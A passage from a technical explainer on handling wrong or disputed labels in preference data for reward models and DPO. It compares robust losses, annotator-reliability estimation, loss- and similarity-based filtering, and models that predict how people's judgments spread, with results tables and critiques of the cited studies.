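$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\left[(1-\epsilon)\ell_A - \epsilon\ell_B\right] + \epsilon\left[(1-\epsilon)\ell_B - \epsilon\ell_A\right]}{1-2\epsilon} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2-\epsilon^2}{1-2\epsilon}\,\ell_A = \ell_A.$$

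The terms in $\ell_B$ cancel, and $(1-\epsilon)^2 - \epsilon^2$ equals $1-2\epsilon$. Training on flipped labels with this loss is therefore the same, on average, as training on correct labels with the ordinary loss.

The drawback is that each label, including a wrong one, has more influence. Reversing a label changes the loss $1/(1-2\epsilon)$ times as much as in ordinary DPO. This factor is about 1.7 at a flip rate of 20% and 5 at 40%. At 50% the denominator is zero and the labels contain no information.

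The three corrections make the same assumption about errors but treat a surprising label very differently. The table shows how strongly one recorded label widens the gap in its own favour when $\epsilon = 0.2$. A negative number means the label narrows the gap.

| Loss | Model gives the recorded label 99% | 50% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Corrected probability | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
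| Label smoothing | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Robust DPO | 0.34 | 0.83 | 1.28 |

With the corrected probability, labels that the model rates as very unlikely have almost no effect on training. This helps if those labels are mistakes but slows learning if the model is wrong. In robust DPO, by contrast, every label keeps widening the gap with a strength of at least 0.33, even after the model has fitted that label. The guarantee holds for averages over many labels, so a network that memorises individual labels may not benefit from it.

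### When the assumed rate is wrong

Projects rarely know their flip rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that values between 5% and 20% cover most real annotation noise, but Gao and colleagues put the range at 20% to 40%. The next table shows what robust DPO learns from many labels when the true preference for A is 90% and the true flip rate is 20%, so that 74% of the labels favour A.

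| Assumed flip rate | Estimated preference for A | Learned difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 98% | 3.89 |
| 30% | above 100% | grows without limit |

If the estimated flip rate is too low, the learned preferences are too weak but still closer to the truth than with no correction. An estimate only 5 points too high makes the difference almost twice as large as it should be. If the estimate is above 26%, no preference could explain so many labels for A, and the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. Strong preferences reach this limit first, so a project that isn't sure of its flip rate should choose a low value.

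A single error rate is also wrong if errors are more common on some pairs than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip*, by Xu and colleagues, estimates a separate rate for each pair and compares these corrections on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model. Xu and colleagues reversed up to 40% of the training labels and trained a 1-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often the model ranked new pairs correctly.

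| Loss | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| Label smoothing | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| Separate rate for each pair | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

In the last row, doubling the errors did no harm, but a program had produced those errors by a fixed rule. It calculated a flip probability from the text of each pair and reversed every label for which that probability exceeded 80%. The probability had a correlation of 0.95 with the average length of the responses, so the program reversed most labels on long pairs and left most labels on short pairs unchanged. The method used length to estimate its flip rates, so it could learn the rule and in effect undo the reversals. Human annotators may also make more mistakes on long responses, but they don't mislabel nearly all of the long pairs.

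With no reversed labels, the method was still about 5 points more accurate than ordinary DPO. However, a language-model judge chose its responses over the starting model's 66.9% of the time, about the same as for ordinary DPO (67.0%).

The theory is also partly circular. Xu and colleagues prove that their loss recovers the correct preferences if the flip rates are right, and that the estimated flip rates converge if the model's preferences are already right. In practice, they alternate between learning preferences and estimating flip rates, starting with a period in which the model's early learning guides the flip rates. In one test with 20% of labels reversed, leaving out that period reduced accuracy from about 98% to between 77% and 85%.

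### Estimating each annotator's reliability

If a project knows who gave each label, it can estimate error rates for individual annotators without knowing any correct answers. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. It works as follows:

1. Guess the true label of every pair, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these guesses and build a *confusion matrix*, which records how often the annotator answers A, B or "tie" when the true label is A, and likewise for the other two.
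3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each true label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that the true label of a pair is $t$ is proportional to

$$\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j},$$

where $\pi_t$ is how common label $t$ is overall, $y_j$ is the label from annotator $j$, and $C^{(j)}_{t,y_j}$ is the chance that this annotator gives that label when the truth is $t$.

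Suppose there are no ties, A and B are equally common, and three annotators are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. The first picks A and the other two pick B. The probability of these votes is $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144$ if A is correct and $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$ if B is correct. A therefore has an 80% probability of being correct, although two of the three annotators picked B. When the program next updates the matrices, it counts each vote for B as 80% of an error.

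The matrix can also capture an annotator's habits. If an annotator often clicks "tie" to avoid choosing, the program learns to give their ties little weight. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) cites earlier studies in which methods of this kind produced high-quality labels from non-expert crowds and outperformed majority voting.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the method to preference data. They used the estimated true labels to train language models with DPO and similar methods. They also weighted each pair based on how much its reliable annotators agreed, ignoring ties. Their formula gives a unanimous vote a weight of 0.88. If the annotators are equally reliable, it gives a three-to-one vote 0.59 and an even split 0.5, so the weighting is fairly mild.

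Huang and colleagues used the individual human labels in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, which had 227 annotators, and injected no errors. Their baseline gave every annotator an equal vote. The table shows length-corrected win rates against an older GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark. SimPO is a variant of DPO that does not use a reference model.

| Labels, starting model and method | Before training | Equal votes | Reliability weighting |
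|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama 3 8B, DPO | 30.3% | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| MultiPref, Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | 49.1% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| MultiPref, Qwen2.5 7B, SimPO | 49.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3 8B, DPO | 30.3% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3 8B, SimPO | 30.3% | 28.6% | 40.3% |

The gains with DPO are small, and the paper lists only one random seed. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the Qwen model trained with DPO on MultiPref scored slightly lower with reliability weighting (77.1%) than without it (78.2%).

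Much of the improvement may come from dropping divided pairs. When all annotators' votes counted equally, 12% of MultiPref pairs were ties. The reliability method raised this to 29%, and Huang and colleagues left all ties out of training, although tie models could have used them. Their method therefore trained on 19% fewer pairs than with equal weighting. This explains the faster training they report, since the time per pass through the data also fell by 19%.

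They did test a simpler filter, which removed labels that the annotators had marked as unsure. It brought the Llama model to 36.1% on AlpacaEval 2 but removed only 4% of labels. A better comparison would drop as many pairs as the reliability method did, choosing those with the closest votes. If that worked equally well, the project would not need to estimate anyone's reliability.

The HelpSteer2 results are harder to interpret because the dataset does not identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a substitute for the annotator's identity, so "annotator 3" may be many different people. They found different scoring patterns across positions, but a position's reliability score cannot be used to tell which people are careful.

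### How a consistent minority becomes unreliable

The Dawid-Skene method assumes that every pair has one true label. Huang and colleagues write that the true label in their method is only a statistical summary and is not meant to impose a single correct answer. Their program still scores each annotator by how often the annotator's labels match it.

Suppose seven of ten annotators prefer detailed answers and three prefer short ones. Annotators judge half of the pairs by length and the rest by factual accuracy, and each follows their own preferences 95% of the time. With enough votes per pair, the estimated true label for the length pairs will usually be the detailed answer. The seven who prefer detail then match the estimated labels 95% of the time. The other three match them on 95% of the factual pairs but only 5% of the length pairs, or 50% overall.

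The program can't distinguish these three people from someone who clicks at random, so it ignores their votes even on factual questions, where they are as accurate as everyone else. More labels would only make their low scores look more certain.

In one pair that Huang and colleagues gave a low weight, a user asked for good ways to keep food warm, and the four annotators split two to two between similar lists of suggestions. The method labeled the first list as better. That may be the list preferred by the annotators who more often agree with others, but there is no reason to think that the other two made a mistake.

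Hard pairs can also make a careful annotator look unreliable. Huang and colleagues claim that their scores account for difficulty, but their confusion matrix uses the same error rates for every pair. An annotator who receives mostly hard pairs will match the estimated labels less often.

Dropping the least reliable annotators also requires a cut-off, and there may be no natural one in the data. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, inconsistency scores varied continuously across annotators, with no distinct unreliable group.

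### Dropping or reversing suspect labels

Most datasets have one label per pair, so there are no votes to compare. A program can instead look for labels that contradict what the reward model has learned from other pairs. Because networks learn general patterns before they memorise errors, a label with a high loss early in training is more likely to be wrong.

*RIME* applied this idea to simulated robots in 2024. At each training step, the program drops labels whose loss is above a threshold. The threshold starts high and falls over time, because a robot learning new behaviour produces clips the reward model has never seen, and even correct labels for them can have a high loss. If the model gives a recorded label a probability below 1 in 1,000, the program reverses the label and trains on it. Before any filtering, *RIME* trains the reward model to predict a bonus for exploring new situations,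 so that an untrained model does not filter the labels.

The researchers randomly flipped up to 30% of the labels. The baseline was PEBBLE, a standard algorithm with no protection against wrong labels. The table shows total reward for the two walking tasks and success rates for the two robot-arm tasks, all with 30% of labels flipped.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
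| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| PEBBLE without the highest-loss labels | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Label smoothing barely helped. Dropping up to 30% of the labels, starting with those with the highest loss, achieved much of RIME's improvement. That limit happened to equal the true flip rate, which a real project wouldn't know. Results varied widely between runs, so the small differences in the Quadruped and Button Press columns could be due to chance.

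More labels still help when a method filters out noisy ones. With 30% of labels flipped, doubling the number of labels raised RIME's reward on Walker from 493 to 741 and its success rate on Button Press from 39% to 80%.

The researchers also tested RIME with human labels. Five students with no background in robotics gave 100 labels to teach the simulated Hopper robot to do backflips. With RIME, the robot learned to do several in a row, clearly outperforming PEBBLE. The researchers report that nearly 40% of the students' labels were wrong according to the reward formula that the 2017 team had written by hand. But that formula had produced a clumsier backflip than human preferences did, so some of these labels may have been reasonable judgments that the formula did not reflect.

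### Filtering by similarity

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* looks for labels that conflict with the scores of similar texts. It uses optimal transport, a way of matching two sets of items with the smallest total mismatch, to match labelled responses to the reward model's predictions. The mismatch is large if the two texts are very different or if the label and the predicted score disagree. The method matches only a set share of the data and leaves out the labels with the largest mismatch. At each step, the reward model trains only on the matched labels.

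To choose this share, the researchers estimate the error rate with Cleanlab, the program that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions. They report these estimates for five public datasets:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
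| Anthropic | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Nobody relabelled the flagged examples to check whether their labels were wrong, and the data preparation may have inflated the higher figures. The Anthropic dataset has about 160,000 comparisons, but the paper reports 321,600 examples, so it seems to treat each response separately, as either good or bad. A good response that lost to a better one would then be labelled "bad", and Cleanlab could flag that label even though the annotator's comparison was correct.

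The main experiment used the three datasets with the lowest estimates. The researchers turned the ratings into "good" and "bad" labels, flipped 20% of the training labels and tested the reward models on unaltered labels. The next table gives the share of variation in the test labels that each method explained. The second column shows the best of the 15 other methods they tried for handling wrong labels.

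| Dataset | No correction | Best other method | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.087 | 0.275 | 0.308 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.395 | 0.456 | 0.461 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.642 | 0.752 | 0.772 |

The method was the best on all three, but only by a small margin. A Qwen policy trained on the resulting rewards had a safety score of 0.745 on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, compared with 0.727 without correction.

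The paper criticises earlier methods for assuming that errors are equally likely on every text. But its own tests flipped labels at fixed rates regardless of the text, so they can't show whether the method works when some texts are more likely to be mislabelled than others.

The paper acknowledges that the filter may fail if errors are systematic. For example, if most annotators favour long answers without reading them, their labels on similar texts will agree, and the filter will keep those labels. If a careful annotator marks a long answer as bad because it contains a mistake, the filter may drop that label because it differs from the others.

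### Predicting the spread of judgments

The methods above are designed to recover a single correct label or score. Reward models can instead predict how people's judgments vary. Zhang and colleagues tested a model that predicts an average score and a spread for each response. On human labels from MultiPref, it was better than an ordinary reward model at recognising pairs on which annotators disagreed, but no better at picking the preferred response. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* builds on a model of this kind.

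Comparisons alone can't determine both the average and the spread of each response's scores. If two responses' average scores differ by 1 and each has a spread of 1, a model with normally distributed scores predicts that 76% of people prefer the better one. It also predicts 76% if the difference and both spreads are 2. The paper adds a second kind of data, called anchors, and compares the resulting model with the simpler model and with ordinary Bradley-Terry models on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

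A mean and a spread can't show whether opinions fall into separate groups, so the model in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) predicts a whole distribution of scores, which can have several peaks. The researchers compared its predictions with repeated human labels in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, and found that the model predicted several peaks more often where people disagreed more.

They also report that annotators' overall preferences fell on opposite sides in 46% of examples and that their judgments formed separate clusters in 37%. They take this as evidence of structured disagreement, but that is hard to establish with four labels per pair. If every pair had one better response and each annotator independently chose the wrong one 14% of the time, about 45% of pairs would still have votes on both sides.

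Other methods model the annotators. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey on annotator disagreement, describes models that learn a list of numbers (an embedding) for each annotator and each item, then combine the two to predict a label. In the earlier example, such a model could learn that three people prefer short answers and still count their votes on factual questions. But it needs many labels from each person, and a new user has none. Models that predict only the overall distribution of labels don't need every annotator to label every item. *Judging with Confidence*, for example, trains language-model judges to predict the distribution of people's preferences instead of a single verdict.

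Reinforcement learning still needs one number per response. Suppose everyone gives one response a 6, while half the people give another a 10 and half give it a 3. The second has the higher average, 6.5, but a cautious developer might choose the first because nobody gives it a low score. With a predicted distribution of scores, developers can make this choice deliberately, but they can't tell whether the people who answered 3 disliked the response or misread it.

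### When errors and minority views produce the same votes

Suppose a project has 1,000 pairs of responses and five labels for each pair. In half of the pairs, one response contains a mistake, and annotators miss it 20% of the time. In the other half, the responses are equally accurate but differ in length, and 20% of people prefer the shorter one. If the project picks annotators at random for each pair, both halves will have the same pattern of votes, with 42% of the pairs in each half splitting four to one.

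If the project keeps only the majority label, the share of correct labels on the factual pairs rises from 80% to 94%. On the other pairs, the share of labels that favour the shorter response falls from 20% to 6%. Filtering this way removes most of the errors but also most of the minority's preferences, and no rule based only on the number of votes could separate the two.

More information about the dissenting annotators can help. The table compares random slips, lasting misunderstandings (such as a false belief about the subject) and minority tastes.

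| Extra data | Random slip | Misunderstanding | Minority taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| The annotator's labels on similar pairs | Mostly agree with the majority | Mostly disagree | Mostly disagree |
| The same pair a week later | Usually a different answer | Usually the same answer | Usually the same answer |
| The annotator's answer after seeing a correction or clearer instructions | Usually changes | Usually changes | Usually stays the same |

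With the numbers above, someone who slips at random would disagree with the correct answer on about two of ten similar pairs, while someone who prefers short answers would choose the shorter response on nearly all ten. Knowing who gave each label is therefore often enough to recognise a slip. It isn't enough to tell a misunderstanding from a preference, because both produce consistent labels. The project would have to check the facts or go back to the annotator, which is expensive, so it could do this for a sample of the pairs on which the same people repeatedly disagree with the majority.
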